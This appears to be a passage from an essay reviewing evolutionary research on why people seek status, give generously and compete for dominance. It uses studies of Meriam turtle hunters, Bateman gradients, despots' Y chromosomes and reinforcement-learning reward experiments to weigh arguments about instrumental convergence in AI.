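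In one year, only 15 of the 97 men aged 16 to 50 went on these long hunts, while 65 men, 16 women and 16 children collected nesting turtles. Islanders readily named the best hunters, and three men received 38% of the nominations. When asked to name the best collectors, they said that "everyone is good if they work hard." This fits the condition above, since collecting a turtle reveals little about skill.

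Smith, Bliege Bird and Bird (2003), in *The benefits of costly signaling*, compared 50 hunters with 48 other men. They used the number of children men had at each age to estimate that a hunter would have 4.0 surviving children by age 50 and another man 1.7. The figures for older men come from small samples, but hunters also had significantly more children after adjusting for age. They started families earlier and had children with more women, and those women were more likely to have a reputation for hard work. Recognised political leaders did not have significantly more children than other men, so influence alone may bring little reproductive benefit on Mer.

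Turtle hunting is a poor way to feed a family when the guests eat the catch, so better-fed families seem unlikely to explain why hunters have more children. Among the 13 men islanders named as the best fishermen, the seven who also hunted turtles had 4.3 surviving children on average, and the six who only fished had 0.7.

Trading favours doesn't explain the hunters' generosity well. The researchers found no sign that people repaid hunters with food, and a feast makes repayment hard to enforce, since each of roughly 175 guests can leave it to the others. Gratitude doesn't explain the hunters' recognition well either, because collectors supply more turtle meat overall and get no such recognition.

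Good health is harder to rule out, and it could also explain the link between status and children elsewhere. Smith and colleagues compared 17 hunters with brothers of about the same age who did not hunt. The hunters averaged 3.1 children and their brothers 1.2, which makes family wealth or standing an unlikely explanation. Smith and colleagues thought this also made genetic inheritance unlikely, but that conclusion is too strong because brothers can differ considerably in their genes and health.

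Their main reply is that if hunters are healthier, hunting may be how other people learn this. But they had not established that islanders judge men by their hunting. In interviews, women said they wanted a kind or hardworking husband and did not mention turtle hunting, although older men said it used to impress a girl's parents. There is good evidence that hunters have more children, but weaker evidence that hunting is the reason.

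### Does an honest signal have to be wasteful?

The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that signals are reliable because they burden the animal that sends them, an idea he called the handicap principle. A peacock's long tail makes it harder to escape predators, so a male that survives with one must be in good condition. Penn and Számadó (2019) reject this idea in *The Handicap Principle*. They argue that selection favours males that use their resources most efficiently, rather than favouring waste because it keeps signals honest, as Zahavi held.

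Many biologists accepted the handicap principle after Grafen published a mathematical model in 1990 that he thought vindicated it. According to Penn and Számadó, the model supports a different idea, in which each male displays as much as is best for him, and males in better condition can sustain more display.

The inequality above supports the critics. It requires that an unskilled man would lose more than B by faking the display, but a skilled man need not lose anything by making it. If he enjoyed hunting so much that c was 0, his turtle would be just as informative. Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, likewise attribute honesty to the potential cost of cheating. Fromhage and Henshaw (2022), in *The balance model of honest sexual signaling*, show that selection can link larger displays to higher quality merely by favouring a rough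 balance between investment in mating and in survival.

The fuel, time and meat that Meriam hunters give up do not alone show that hunting is an honest signal. We would also need to know what an unskilled man would lose by trying, which nobody has measured. But faking is probably difficult, because outside the nesting season a man can supply a turtle only by catching one at sea. So costly signalling could still explain the hunting even if the handicap principle is wrong.

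### Competing to be chosen

In 1998 the biologist Gilbert Roberts described a related process, competitive altruism, in which people try to outgive one another because others choose partners partly by their generosity. Suppose Ann and Ben both want to work with Carol, and each values working with her at 10 more than working with anyone else. If Ben gives 3 to the group, Ann can win Carol's favour by giving 4, and Ben can respond by giving 5. The bidding could continue until the gifts are worth nearly 10, and whoever loses doesn't get their gifts back.

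Carol may want a generous partner partly because she expects to benefit from the generosity, even if it isn't a sign of strength or skill.

Hardy and Van Vugt tested this idea in three experiments (*Nice guys finish first*, 2006). Hardy's doctoral thesis of the same name (2007) describes them in more detail. In the first, 66 students played in groups of three. Each received 100 pence and could put any amount into a group fund, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally, so students got back only two thirds of a penny for each penny they put in. Before playing again, half of the groups saw what each member had given.

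| | Groups that saw individual gifts | Groups that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Average gift, first round | 59p | 57p |
| Average gift, second round | 68p | 57p |
| Correlation between giving and status | 0.60 | −0.13 |
| Highest giver chosen as leader | 82% | 36% |

Groups choosing at random would have picked the highest giver 33% of the time. However, the status score included ratings of how well each person earned money for the group, so a high giver would score well almost automatically. The second experiment avoided this problem by asking about status, respect and influence. In 50 groups of three, students took money from a shared pot, and those who took less received higher ratings. The others also preferred them as partners for a later game, rating them 5.8 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.2 for those who took the most.

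In the third experiment, 37 students watched four players, whose choices the experimenters had in fact fixed, and rated each player's status. Each student then divided £5 with one of the players.

| Player | Had | Gave to the group | Status rating | Later received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £10 | £5 | 6.0 | £1.52 |
| B | £5 | £5 | 8.1 | £2.13 |
| C | £10 | £1 | 2.7 | £0.29 |
| D | £5 | £1 | 3.9 | £0.77 |

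A and B gave the same amount, but B, who gave everything they had, gained more status. The students evidently rewarded willingness to sacrifice more than wealth, which fits competitive altruism better than the idea that gifts advertise resources.

Player B gave £4 more than player D and later received only £1.36 more, so the figures don't support Hardy's conclusion that the generous players ended up better off. B would need three partners who each gave that much extra to make up the difference. Whether generous players recover what they gave therefore depends on how many people hear about their generosity and how long they remember it.

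Generosity can also make a person less likely to be chosen for some positions. In Kellogg Insight's *Nice Guys Finish Last*, the psychologist Robert Livingston says giving to the group raises a person's prestige but makes them look less tough. The Stanford Graduate School of Business (2011) reports that in this research, groups facing a mock competition with another group were more likely to choose a dominant representative than a prestigious one.

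Evidence from foragers is harder to interpret. *Polygyny without wealth* describes a gift game in which BaYaka adults each had three honey sticks to give to anyone else in their camp. In one camp the most popular man received 17, while the average man got 4.5. Men who had had several wives tended to receive more sticks, but this link rests on only five of the 44 men in this part of the study. These men were not noticeably taller or stronger. Extra in-laws don't explain their popularity either, because none of them had more than one wife in the same camp.

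But the game measured gifts received, so it doesn't show that these men were generous. The most popular men in two of the camps were the spokesmen, who direct how people share goods from outsiders and usually end up with a larger portion. The wives may have wanted husbands with many friends who could help feed the children while the husbands were away.

### When prestige makes leaders generous

Henrich and colleagues modelled when people who already have prestige would benefit from being more generous. In their model, a leader and followers form a group of n people. Anyone who cooperates loses an amount c and produces a benefit b that the whole group shares equally. The leader acts first, and each follower copies the leader with probability p.

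In a group of 11 with c = 1 and b = 3, each person's share of one contribution is 3/11, or about 0.27, so a follower whom nobody copies loses 0.73 by cooperating. If p is 0.5, a leader who cooperates instead of defecting persuades five of the ten followers to do the same, on average. Their contributions return 1.36 to the leader, for a net gain of 0.64. At p = 0.2, the leader would lose by cooperating. In a large group, the condition for the leader to gain by cooperating is approximately pb > c.

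This reasoning suggests that selection could favour generosity in leaders, but a gene that makes leaders generous may also affect followers, who lose by giving and don't inspire others to give. Large groups have many followers for each leader, so such a gene would spread easily only in small groups. Cooperation in larger groups also depends on followers keeping the habits they copy. If they cooperate only out of deference or fear, cooperation rarely spreads.

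Henrich and colleagues cite an experiment that fits the model well. After a trivia contest, the experimenters gave some players gold stars and applause, supposedly for doing well but in fact at random. Pairs then played a game in which each player could cooperate or defect. Players with stars cooperated 55% of the time when they moved first, compared with 33% for players without stars. Prestige had not made the starred players kinder in general, because they cooperated only 13% of the time when they moved second and nobody could follow their example.

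*Giving for Glory in Social Dilemmas*, an earlier draft of Hardy and Van Vugt (2006), reports a similar effect of rank. The researchers randomly chose some of 57 students to be coordinators, whose only extra duty was to report the group's results. Coordinators gave to the group 81% of the time, compared with 65% for ordinary members. The coordinators may have wanted to set an example or live up to the position.

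### Gathering goods in order to give them away

The potlatch, a ceremonial feast among the Indigenous peoples of North America's north-west coast, combined acquisition and generosity. Chiefs gathered food and valuables and gave them to people from neighbouring villages, sometimes in fierce competition with other chiefs. The potlatch fits the signalling condition because a gift that a rich household could easily spare might ruin a poor one.

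Such gifts can put people in debt as well as inform them about the giver. In Melanesia, local leaders known as Big Men organise their followers' work and give away what it produces. Henrich and colleagues note that this indebts the recipients and extends the leader's influence. Trading favours is therefore part of how generosity brings Big Men power, although it is a poor explanation of Meriam turtle hunting.

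Whether to keep goods or give them away depends on what each would achieve. A turtle yields about 50 kilograms of meat, which is more than one household can eat before it spoils, so a hunter without a freezer loses little by sharing most of it. Cattle stay alive, breed and can be left to children, so their owner loses more by giving them away. Keeping goods also makes more sense when the owner can defend them, while giving them away makes more sense when neighbours can choose whom to work with.

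Generosity isn't evidence against the instrumental convergence thesis when the giver gains influence in return, because the thesis predicts that agents will acquire resources, not that they will keep them. A chief who spent years accumulating wealth and gave it all away in a few days could have been seeking rank the whole time.

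## Why do men and women differ in seeking dominance?

Men and women both seek status, but men are much more willing to fight. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime reported in its *Global Study on Homicide* (2019) that about 90% of homicide suspects worldwide were men. The usual evolutionary explanation is that in many species, winning a dangerous contest can add more to a male's number of offspring than to a female's.

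### What an extra mate is worth

The geneticist Angus Bateman argued in *Intra-sexual selection in Drosophila* (1948) that a male fruit fly has more offspring the more females he mates with, whereas a female's offspring are limited by the number of eggs she can produce. He thought the underlying cause was that females make far fewer sex cells than males, according to *Bateman gradients from first principles*. Biologists now use the term Bateman gradient for the slope of the line relating an animal's number of offspring to its number of mates.

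Robert Trivers broadened the argument in *Parental Investment and Sexual Selection* (1972). Parental investment is anything a parent does for one offspring that improves its chances but leaves the parent less able to invest in others. A female mammal carries and nurses her young, and in that time a male may be able to father several more litters. Trivers predicted that the sex that invests less will compete for the sex that invests more. The roles should therefore reverse where males do the caring, and in some species they do. Fromonteil, Marie-Orleach and colleagues (2023) note in *Sexual selection in females and the evolution of polyandry* that male pipefish carry the eggs in a pouch and females compete for mates.

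Suppose a group has ten males and ten females, and every female raises four young however many males she mates with. If the animals pair off, every male also has four. But a few males might take most of the mates:

| Number of males | Mates each | Offspring each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

Males still average four offspring, since every offspring has one father. But each extra mate gives a male four more offspring and a female none. Reproductive skew is therefore high among the males and zero among the females.

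Now suppose a male with one mate can fight for the top position, but will die without offspring if he loses. He would have four offspring if he didn't fight and 16 if he won, so fighting raises his expected number of offspring if his chance of winning is above 25%. If a female fought to the death over a feeding site that would let her raise six young instead of four, her chance of winning would have to be above 67%. The five males without mates, like Grafen's desperadoes, have no offspring to lose, so almost any chance of winning is worth taking.

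High skew doesn't by itself show that fighting helps males reproduce. *Bateman's principles and human sex roles* points out that random mating can also make males more unequal than females. If the males in the table had drawn lots for their mates, a more aggressive male would have had no better chance of mating.

### The failed repetition of Bateman's experiment

Bateman inferred which flies had mated from their offspring. He gave each fly a different visible mutation, kept three or five flies of each sex in a bottle for a few days, and looked for offspring that showed one mutation from each parent. A quarter of each pair's offspring should have shown both mutations.

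Gowaty, Kim and Anderson (2012), in *No evidence of sexual selection in a repetition of Bateman's classic study*, repeated Bateman's experiment with 46 groups of flies and found both mutations in only 15% of the 8,093 offspring. Offspring with both mutations were also scarce when the researchers kept flies in single pairs, where no competition for mates was possible. Many flies that inherited both mutations had evidently died before anyone could count them, so the method missed matings. Of the 43 males it classed as having had no mates, 15 had fathered a total of 245 offspring.

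This shows that Bateman's method could not reliably measure what he wanted it to, but his conclusion could still be right. Hoquet, Bridges and Gowaty (2020), in *Bateman's Data*, reexamined his handwritten notes and found that 38 of his 65 groups had roughly the expected proportions of offspring. The gradients of males and females did not differ significantly in any of the 38. However, a test on at most five flies of each sex could detect only a very large difference.

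Better evidence supports Bateman's main claim. *Evidence for stronger sexual selection in males than in females* (Davies, Janicke and Morrow, 2023) reports an experiment in which researchers watched fruit flies mate and used an eye-colour marker that avoided the problem of dying offspring. The gradient was steeper in males, but few females mated again, so the experiment provides little evidence about how extra mates affect females' reproductive success. *Darwinian sex roles confirmed across the animal kingdom* (Janicke, Häderer and colleagues, 2016) pooled 72 studies of 66 species and also found a steeper gradient in males on average. The sex difference was larger in species where females provide the care, as Trivers would predict.

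Females often have a positive gradient too. Across 77 species, Fromonteil and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.41 between a female's number of mates and her reproductive success. But Kokko and Jennions (2023) warn in *Is more always better when it comes to mating?* that the extra mates may not cause the higher success, because large females may both attract more males and lay more eggs.

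### How unequal human reproduction is

*Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals* (Ross, Hooper et al., 2023) compared records of 80,223 people in 90 societies with data on 49 other mammal species. Its index of reproductive inequality is zero when individuals differ only as much as chance would produce if all had equal prospects. On average, reproduction was more unequal among men than among women, but the gap was smaller than in most other mammals. Even in societies where polygyny was common, the gap was far smaller than in polygynous mammals.

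More than 80% of societies allow a man to have several wives, but in most of them few men do. Among foragers, only about 14% of married men have more than one wife. Ross and colleagues think this is partly because human children need a great deal from both parents. A man with two wives has to divide his land, food or time between two sets of children, so a second wife adds less to his reproductive success than a second mate adds to a stag's. This explanation also predicts that reproductive success should be more unequal among women than among other female mammals, but overall it was not.

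Men's skew was not significantly lower in societies that require monogamy. A rich man with one wife can still raise more children than a poor man can. But in 19 societies with more detailed data, men's skew was higher where more women shared a husband. Most of the human data come from people's reports about their own children, so affairs could make the true skew higher or lower.

These findings suggest that men have usually gained fewer offspring by reaching the top than males of most other mammals have. If the top male in the example had 6 offspring instead of 16, a male with one mate would need a 67% chance of winning for a fight to the death to be worthwhile, the same as the female.

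### Despots and Y chromosomes

Some men have had far more children than these averages suggest. In *Despotism and Differential Reproduction* (1986), the anthropologist Laura Betzig compared societies around the world and argued that men who could harm others without being punished used that power to gain wives and concubines. Rulers of several early empires kept hundreds of women or more. The best-known case is Moulay Ismail, sultan of Morocco from 1672 to 1727, who had 888 children by one count.

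This is strong evidence that despots used power to get access to women, but weaker evidence of how many children they had. Some women in a palace were servants, and chroniclers had reasons to exaggerate. Despots were also so rare that, however much they wanted power, their own children would barely change how common that desire was. If a million men average two surviving children and their ruler has 800, the ruler's children make up only 0.04% of the next generation. Large states are only a few thousand years old, so their rulers cannot explain motives that evolved earlier.

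A despot's brothers, sons and officials may have benefited too, and some geneticists have looked for signs of this in the Y chromosome, which passes from father to son. *The Genetic Legacy of the Mongols* (Zerjal et al., 2003) reported closely related Y chromosomes in about 8% of men across a large region of Asia and attributed them to Genghis Khan and his male relatives. But nobody has a sample of Genghis Khan's DNA, and Wei et al. (2018) traced the lineage to ordinary Mongols who lived well before him.

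*A recent bottleneck of Y chromosome diversity coincides with a global change in culture* (Karmin et al., 2015) found a more widespread pattern, in which the diversity of male lineages fell sharply between about 8,000 and 4,000 years ago while that of female lineages did not. At the lowest point, the estimated effective population of women was about 17 times that of men. Geneticists infer effective population size from genetic diversity, not from a count of fathers, so popular accounts were wrong to conclude that only one man reproduced for every 17 women.

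Zeng, Aw and Feldman (2018) proposed that Y-chromosome diversity fell because of war between clans of men who shared a male ancestor. When a clan was wiped out, its Y chromosome disappeared with it. Guyon and colleagues (2024) argued that violence isn't needed to explain the decline, because diversity would also fall if some clans grew and split faster than others.

A small example shows how this could happen without harems. Suppose there are ten clans of ten men, and the men in each clan share a Y chromosome. In every generation, the men of one clan have no sons, the men of another have two each and their clan splits in two, and every other man has one. Men then have quite similar numbers of sons, since 80% have exactly one. But the last shared male-line ancestor of two men from different clans would have lived only about 45 generations ago, on average. If the same numbers of sons were spread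 among the men at random, the average would be about 495 generations.

The bottleneck could therefore reflect polygyny, war or uneven growth. If clans won land by fighting, power could still have brought benefits, but the clan would have shared them, as at Ngogo, rather than one dominant man receiving them. Ross and colleagues interpret the genetic evidence and the difference in body size between the sexes as signs of mild to moderate polygyny in our past.

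### What men gain from strength and from partners

Men are only 7–8% taller than women on average, but they have about 90% more upper-body strength. Such a large difference would make sense if ancestral men often fought one another. In the meta-analysis by Lidborg and colleagues, the correlation between men's strength and their reproduction was 0.14, so strength accounts for about 2% of the variation in men's reproduction. Almost all of this evidence came from high-fertility populations, which makes it more relevant to the past, but it covers only 897 men. It also compares men only with other men, so it can't show that strength helps men more than women.

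*A matter of time* (Andersson, Jalovaara and colleagues, 2023) tested Bateman's claims on both sexes. The study used national registers to follow 219,086 Finns up to the age of 46 and counted every partner each person had lived with, married or not. People who had lived with more partners tended to have more children, and the link was stronger for men (0.157) than for women (0.061).

However, this was mainly because people who had never lived with a partner, about 8% of the total, had few children. Among everyone else, people with more partners tended to have fewer children. The exception was the poorest quarter of men, among whom those with five or more partners had almost half a child more than those with one. In the richest quarter, both men and women with that many partners had about half a child fewer. Years spent living with a partner predicted family size better than the number of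 partners did, especially for men.

Contraception makes Finland a poor guide to our ancestors. But the results show that men do not automatically gain from having more partners, even in a society where both sexes are free to change partners. Most of these men gained mainly by finding a partner at all and staying with her. A man who risks remaining single may therefore have more reason to compete than one who already has a partner.

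### How females compete

Females also have reason to seek rank. Shivani, Huchard and Lukas (2022), in *The effect of dominance rank on female reproductive success in social mammals*, pooled 444 estimates from 86 species and found that high-ranking females generally reproduced more successfully. They warn that biases in the published research may have inflated the result.

Dominance benefited females most in species where one dominant female breeds and the others help raise her young, as in wolves and meerkats. A subordinate female in these groups is much like a male without a mate, because she has few or no young to lose and could have many if she took over the top position. Females in these species should therefore fight for the same reason that males do in some others.

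*The evolution of male–female dominance relations in primate societies* (Huchard, Kappeler and colleagues, 2025) compared contests between male and female primates and found that neither sex clearly dominated in most populations. Males won more than 90% of these contests in fewer than a fifth of the populations with enough data. Females tended to have more power where they had more control over mating, for example where the sexes were similar in size or lived in pairs.

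Influential Tsimane women have healthier children, which suggests that women can gain from influence too. Women may also gain from having several partners. According to Andersson and colleagues, Pimbwe women in Tanzania who married more than twice had greater reproductive success, while men who married several times did not. Ross and colleagues suggest that monogamy can increase competition among women where wealth is very unequal, because each rich man can marry only one woman. Families may then compete by offering dowries.

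Upbringing and social rules also affect who competes. In *Gender Differences in Competition* (2009), Gneezy, Leonard and List asked people to throw balls into a bucket. Participants chose between a fixed payment for each success and a higher one paid only if they beat an opponent. Among the patriarchal Maasai of Tanzania, 50% of men and 26% of women chose to compete. Among the Khasi of India, who pass property down through women, 54% of women and 39% of men did. The experiment shows that women are not generally reluctant to compete. It doesn't show that culture could reverse the sex difference in violence, because nobody risked injury.

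### Could AI develop "along female lines"?

*Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (Shermer, 2017) quotes Pinker's suggestion that AI might develop "along female lines", able to solve problems without wanting to kill or dominate anyone. Women are as intelligent as men and much less violent, so high intelligence doesn't require a strong taste for violence. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an intelligent machine must want to dominate people, but a weaker one to Bostrom, who agrees that intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

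In his comparison, Pinker also treats restraint as a lack of ambition, when it may only reflect differences in what each sex stands to gain and lose. In the example of the ten males and ten females, selection favoured males and females alike for leaving more young. Males fought at a 25% chance of winning, while females held back when their chance was below 67%, because their prizes differed. If the female's prize were as large as the male's, she should fight at the same odds.

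The psychologist Anne Campbell offered another explanation in *Staying Alive* (1999). She argued that infants in our evolutionary past depended more on their mother's survival than on their father's, so selection made women more careful about physical danger. If she is right, women's restraint comes partly from a stronger concern with self-preservation, which is one of Bostrom's convergent goals. An AI with similar priorities might avoid fights it could lose but still seek resources and influence in safer ways.

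Pinker's argument is stronger for aggression that evolved to win mates, since a chess robot has no need to reproduce. Food and safety, which females also need to raise their young, are useful for many more purposes. Evidence that females compete for rank mainly to secure food would therefore strengthen the case for instrumental convergence. However, Shivani and colleagues expected high rank to benefit females more where food was scarce, but found that the benefit was similar across ecological conditions. They concluded that competition over breeding and social position mattered more than competition over food.

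None of this research settles whether men and women want influence equally but pursue it in different ways. Most of it measures offspring, rank or the outcomes of contests, and a woman who avoids a fight may want what the winner gets as much as a man who joins in.

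## Do people want reproductive success, or the things that once brought it?

People might seek rank and wealth because they want to leave descendants. Or natural selection may have made them want rank and wealth for their own sake, in which case they would keep wanting both even if neither still led to children.

### Two evolutionary views of behaviour

Evolutionary researchers argued about this in the 1980s. Tooby and Cosmides, who were firmly on one side, describe the dispute in *The Past Explains the Present* (1990). They count as opponents Betzig, the biologist Richard Alexander and the anthropologist Paul Turke, who looked for ways in which people's present behaviour maximises their fitness. The primatologist Robin Dunbar suggested that many different social systems could follow from one rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity."

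On this view, people behave as if they were maximising their number of descendants, and adjust when conditions change, even if they never think about that number. Betzig's despots seem to fit, since they used their power to get wives and concubines in one empire after another. Tooby and Cosmides admit that hardly anyone held the view consistently, and that Turke tried to combine it with Tooby and Cosmides's own.

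Tooby, Cosmides and the anthropologist Donald Symons replied that selection can only have fitted people to past conditions. An animal gets its genes at conception, before it meets the conditions it will live in, so its behaviour suits those conditions only as far as they resemble its ancestors'. They thought their opponents confused ultimate explanations with proximate ones by treating what selection favours as what the animal wants. Symons doubted that any mind could pursue fitness as such. One difficulty is that a person learns how many grandchildren a decision led to only decades later.

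Tooby and Cosmides called organisms adaptation-executers because they act on motives that once raised fitness, without aiming at fitness itself. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used the phrase in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) and illustrated it with taste. Sugar and fat were scarce and valuable fifty thousand years ago. They are now cheap enough for people to eat harmful amounts, but taste buds have not changed, so ice cream still tastes good.

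The contrast between executing adaptations and pursuing reproductive success is less sharp than the slogan suggests. A chess program executes instructions, but it is still useful to describe it as trying to win, because it finds good replies to moves its programmers never considered. People might likewise execute adaptations so flexible that they nearly always end up with as many descendants as they could have had. The two views therefore make different predictions mainly where conditions have changed since those adaptations evolved, and the small families of rich people in modern countries are the obvious test. The link between status and children in the 33 nonindustrial societies fits both views.

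### Why a useful means could become an end

Several economists have tried to explain why people who wanted only descendants might leave fewer of them than people who desired status for itself. This needs explaining because people who wanted only descendants could seek status when it helped and ignore it when it didn't, so a separate desire for status may seem wasteful.

One reason is that people have too few children to learn from. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, imagine a choice between two ways of life. Option A brings two children with probability 2/3 and otherwise one, an average of 1.67. Option B brings two with probability 1/3 and otherwise one, an average of 1.33. Someone who cares only about children tries each option once, commits to whichever brought more, and tosses a coin if the two tie. They commit to A only two thirds of the time,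 so they average 1.56 children afterwards. Someone born with a taste for A always chooses it and averages 1.67.

The difference is small, but if the two types started out equally common and kept these averages, the type with the taste would be about 31 times as common as the other after 50 generations. The person without the taste would correct the mistake very slowly through experience, and would still choose wrongly about 6% of the time after trying each option ten times.

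An inborn taste works less well for things that change quickly. Food has always helped people survive, so selection could build in a liking for it, but where to find food may differ from week to week. Robson's *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001) analysed this split between inherited tastes and learning as a bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown odds. Selection fixes how much each prize is worth to the gambler, who learns from experience which machine pays out. People could likewise inherit a desire for status and learn whether hunting, healing or oratory earns it where they live.

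Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, show more precisely when a taste for an intermediate step is worth having. In their model, an animal can accept an option, such as eating some food, or reject it. It survives to reproduce with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects. It has estimates of both, which may be wrong. Survival is worth 1 to the animal, and the act of accepting is worth y for its own sake. It accepts if

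y + (its estimate of p) > (its estimate of q).

If the animal interprets its information perfectly, the best value of y is zero. It should care only about the outcome, because any liking for the act itself would sometimes lead it to accept when it should refuse.

In one of their examples, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the animal perceives it exactly. The true value of q is always 1/3, but the animal's estimate of it is a random number between 0 and 1. The table gives the animal's chance of surviving to reproduce.

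| | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Cares only about the outcome (y = 0) | 50.0% |
| Also likes the act, a third as much as success (y = 1/3) | 52.5% |
| Likes the act so much that it always accepts (y = 1) | 50.0% |
| Cares only about the outcome and knows q | 55.6% |

A moderate liking for the act partly makes up for the animal's ignorance, but an overpowering one eliminates the benefit. The animal in this example overestimates how well it will do by rejecting the option, but another example shows that a built-in liking or dislike can help even when an animal's estimates are right on average.

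The best value of y depends on how the animal errs when the two options seem about equally good, not on how valuable the act is overall. An animal needs no extra taste for a very useful act if it already understands what the act leads to. So even if people want status intensely, we can't conclude that status brought our ancestors many children.

This model also gives some support to the view that ambition comes from ordinary reasoning. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that people who like sex, and know how courtship leads to it, don't need a separate taste for courtship. They mention status as another indirect route to sex, and suggest that people may understand their social world better than the dangers of hunting. If our ancestors could see what high rank would bring them, selection may have done little to make them want rank for its own sake.

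In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (2012), the economists Luis Rayo and Arthur Robson classify people's wants differently, treating food, sex and prestige as things people want for their own sake and money as the clearest example of a means. They took prestige from an existing list of pleasures, so their paper doesn't provide new evidence that people want it for its own sake. In their model, a person still wants offspring but also has tastes for other things, and so would give up some expected offspring for more food.

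These models show that selection could turn a means into an end, but not that it did so with status. They also assume that people weigh costs and benefits much as economists suppose. Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, criticises Robson for neglecting other evolutionary accounts, in which people rely on specialised mental mechanisms and simple rules of thumb. But people could seek status without aiming to leave descendants under those accounts too.

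### Why people compare themselves with others

People with plenty are dissatisfied when their neighbours have more, which a taste for wealth doesn't explain. One explanation is that rivals compete for the same mates, so only relative wealth matters. *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (Rayo and Becker, 2007) offers another, which works even if selection rewards only the absolute amount a person obtains.

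They assume that the brain can produce only a limited range of happiness and can't detect very small differences. Suppose happiness runs from 0 to 100 points, and a forager can't notice a difference of less than 2. If the scale covers every haul from 0 to 1,000 fruits evenly, a place that yields 10 more fruits adds only 1 point, and she can't tell that it is better. If the scale covers only hauls from 50 to 150, the same 10 fruits add 10 points. Happiness is therefore a better guide to action when it is most sensitive around the result she should expect if she chooses well, so the scale has to move when conditions change.

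Her past results help show what she should expect, so a haul that once delighted her comes to seem ordinary. Her neighbours' results also help, because they share her weather. If she brings home 60 fruits, she has probably chosen well if her neighbours average 40, and badly if they average 80. In the simplest version of the model, Rayo and Becker find that her happiness should depend only on whether she beats her neighbours' average. When they add lasting differences between people, her happiness depends on whether she has improved more than her neighbours have.

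This could explain why people keep competing long after they have enough to live on. Their satisfaction depends on a standard that rises with their own success and with everyone else's. Robson and Samuelson (2011) add in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities* that selection may have led people to overestimate how satisfying the things they want will be. Someone could then work for years towards a promotion, enjoy it briefly and start wanting the next one.

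If Rayo and Becker are right, some human competitiveness is a side effect of how a limited brain measures success. A forager can feel worse when her neighbour does well even if she has no need to take anything from him. But the argument applies mainly to comparisons with people who face similar conditions, because only those people's results help her judge her own choices. It therefore explains envy of a neighbour better than a wish to command strangers.

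### An experiment with simulated agents

The economists worked out by algebra which desires would serve an agent best. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), used a computer to search for such desires. Their method was reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a numerical reward after each action and gradually learns to act in ways that bring more reward. A reward function sets the reward for each situation.

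The researchers kept reward separate from fitness. They defined fitness as the number of times an agent ate during its life, then tried many reward functions to see which gave agents the highest fitness. One function rewarded only eating, the equivalent of wanting only reproductive success.

In the first experiment, an agent lived on a grid of 36 squares divided into four rooms, with boxes in two of the corners. A closed box held food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. At each step, an open box had a 10% chance of closing with fresh food inside. The boxes stayed in the same corners throughout an agent's life, but those corners varied between agents.

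The team tested 54,000 reward functions on agents that lived for 10,000 steps. The best one gave a reward of 0.3 or 0.7 for having just eaten, depending on the state of the boxes. It also gave 0.1 or 0.2 for having just opened a box, although opening a box adds nothing to fitness. Agents with this reward function learned to run back and forth between the boxes and eat from both. Agents with the best reward function based only on eating mostly waited beside one box for it to close.

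In another version, the agents lived twice as long but the boxes stayed empty for the first half of their lives. The best reward function again favoured opening boxes, so the agents practised on empty boxes and were ready when food appeared. Some other reward functions led agents to keep both boxes open even more of the time, but these agents neglected to eat, so a taste for a means can become strong enough to defeat its original purpose.

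The second experiment produced a much larger difference. A simulated bird searched three dead-end corridors for a worm, which it could see only when it reached the worm's square. Once it ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. This time the researchers varied how much reward the bird got for eating and how much for doing something it had not done recently. The table gives average results over 200 lives of 10,000 steps each.

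| Reward for | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| Nothing, so the bird moves at random | 60.5 |
| Eating and novelty, in the best proportion | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating did worst because it planned as if worms stayed where it had found them. As a result, it usually got stuck after its first meal. The best reward function gave novelty nearly seven times as much weight as eating. The bird still expected worms to reappear in the same place, but this error mattered little because the reward for novelty kept it searching every corridor.

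The search for the best reward function included the one that rewarded only eating, so the best could not have done worse. The experiments show how much better it can do, and that the advantage comes from the agents' limitations. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that in the first experiment, an agent rewarded only for eating could eventually learn the best behaviour if it had enough time and its world stayed the same. Our ancestors had short lives and imperfect knowledge, so they were more like the simulated agents. But the agents lived alone, so the experiments can't show whether rewarding status would also have helped.

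### A drive's history and a person's reasons

The researchers searched for a reward function for the bird and kept whatever led it to eat more, so they kept curiosity as a means to food. The bird itself found new things rewarding whether or not they led to a worm.

Likewise, if the desire for status spread because it led to more surviving children, "instrumentally useful" describes the history of the desire, not the reasoning of anyone who has it. The difference affects how people behave when circumstances change. Suppose two people are campaigning to be mayor, one because she wants the town to have a hospital and the other because he wants to be mayor. If a charity offers to build the hospital, she no longer has a reason to run, but he does. Omohundro's chess robot is like the first candidate, because it would stop seeking money if money no longer improved its chess. Selection could have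 produced people like the second candidate because status used to lead to more surviving children.

Much human ambition may nevertheless come from ordinary means-end reasoning, since almost anyone can see that money and influence help them get other things they want. The Tsimane woman who insisted on joining the committee for a new well may have enjoyed having influence, or she may just have wanted the well in a convenient place.

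Strong feelings about power don't rule this out, because people can also learn to find a means rewarding. Rayo and Robson note that brain scans once seemed unable to distinguish responses to money from responses to sex, and that later work found only subtle differences. Nobody inherited a specific taste for money, so if it can produce a response so similar to the one sex produces, an intense desire for power could be learned too.

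Psychologists faced the same problem with curiosity. Some thought animals learned it because exploring had led to food or comfort. According to Singh and colleagues, two findings persuaded most psychologists otherwise. Babies explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring brings rewards. Exploring also stays rewarding when it leads to nothing else, whereas a learned reward fades unless it continues to predict something the animal already wants. Hungry rats will sometimes explore a new space instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to reach one.

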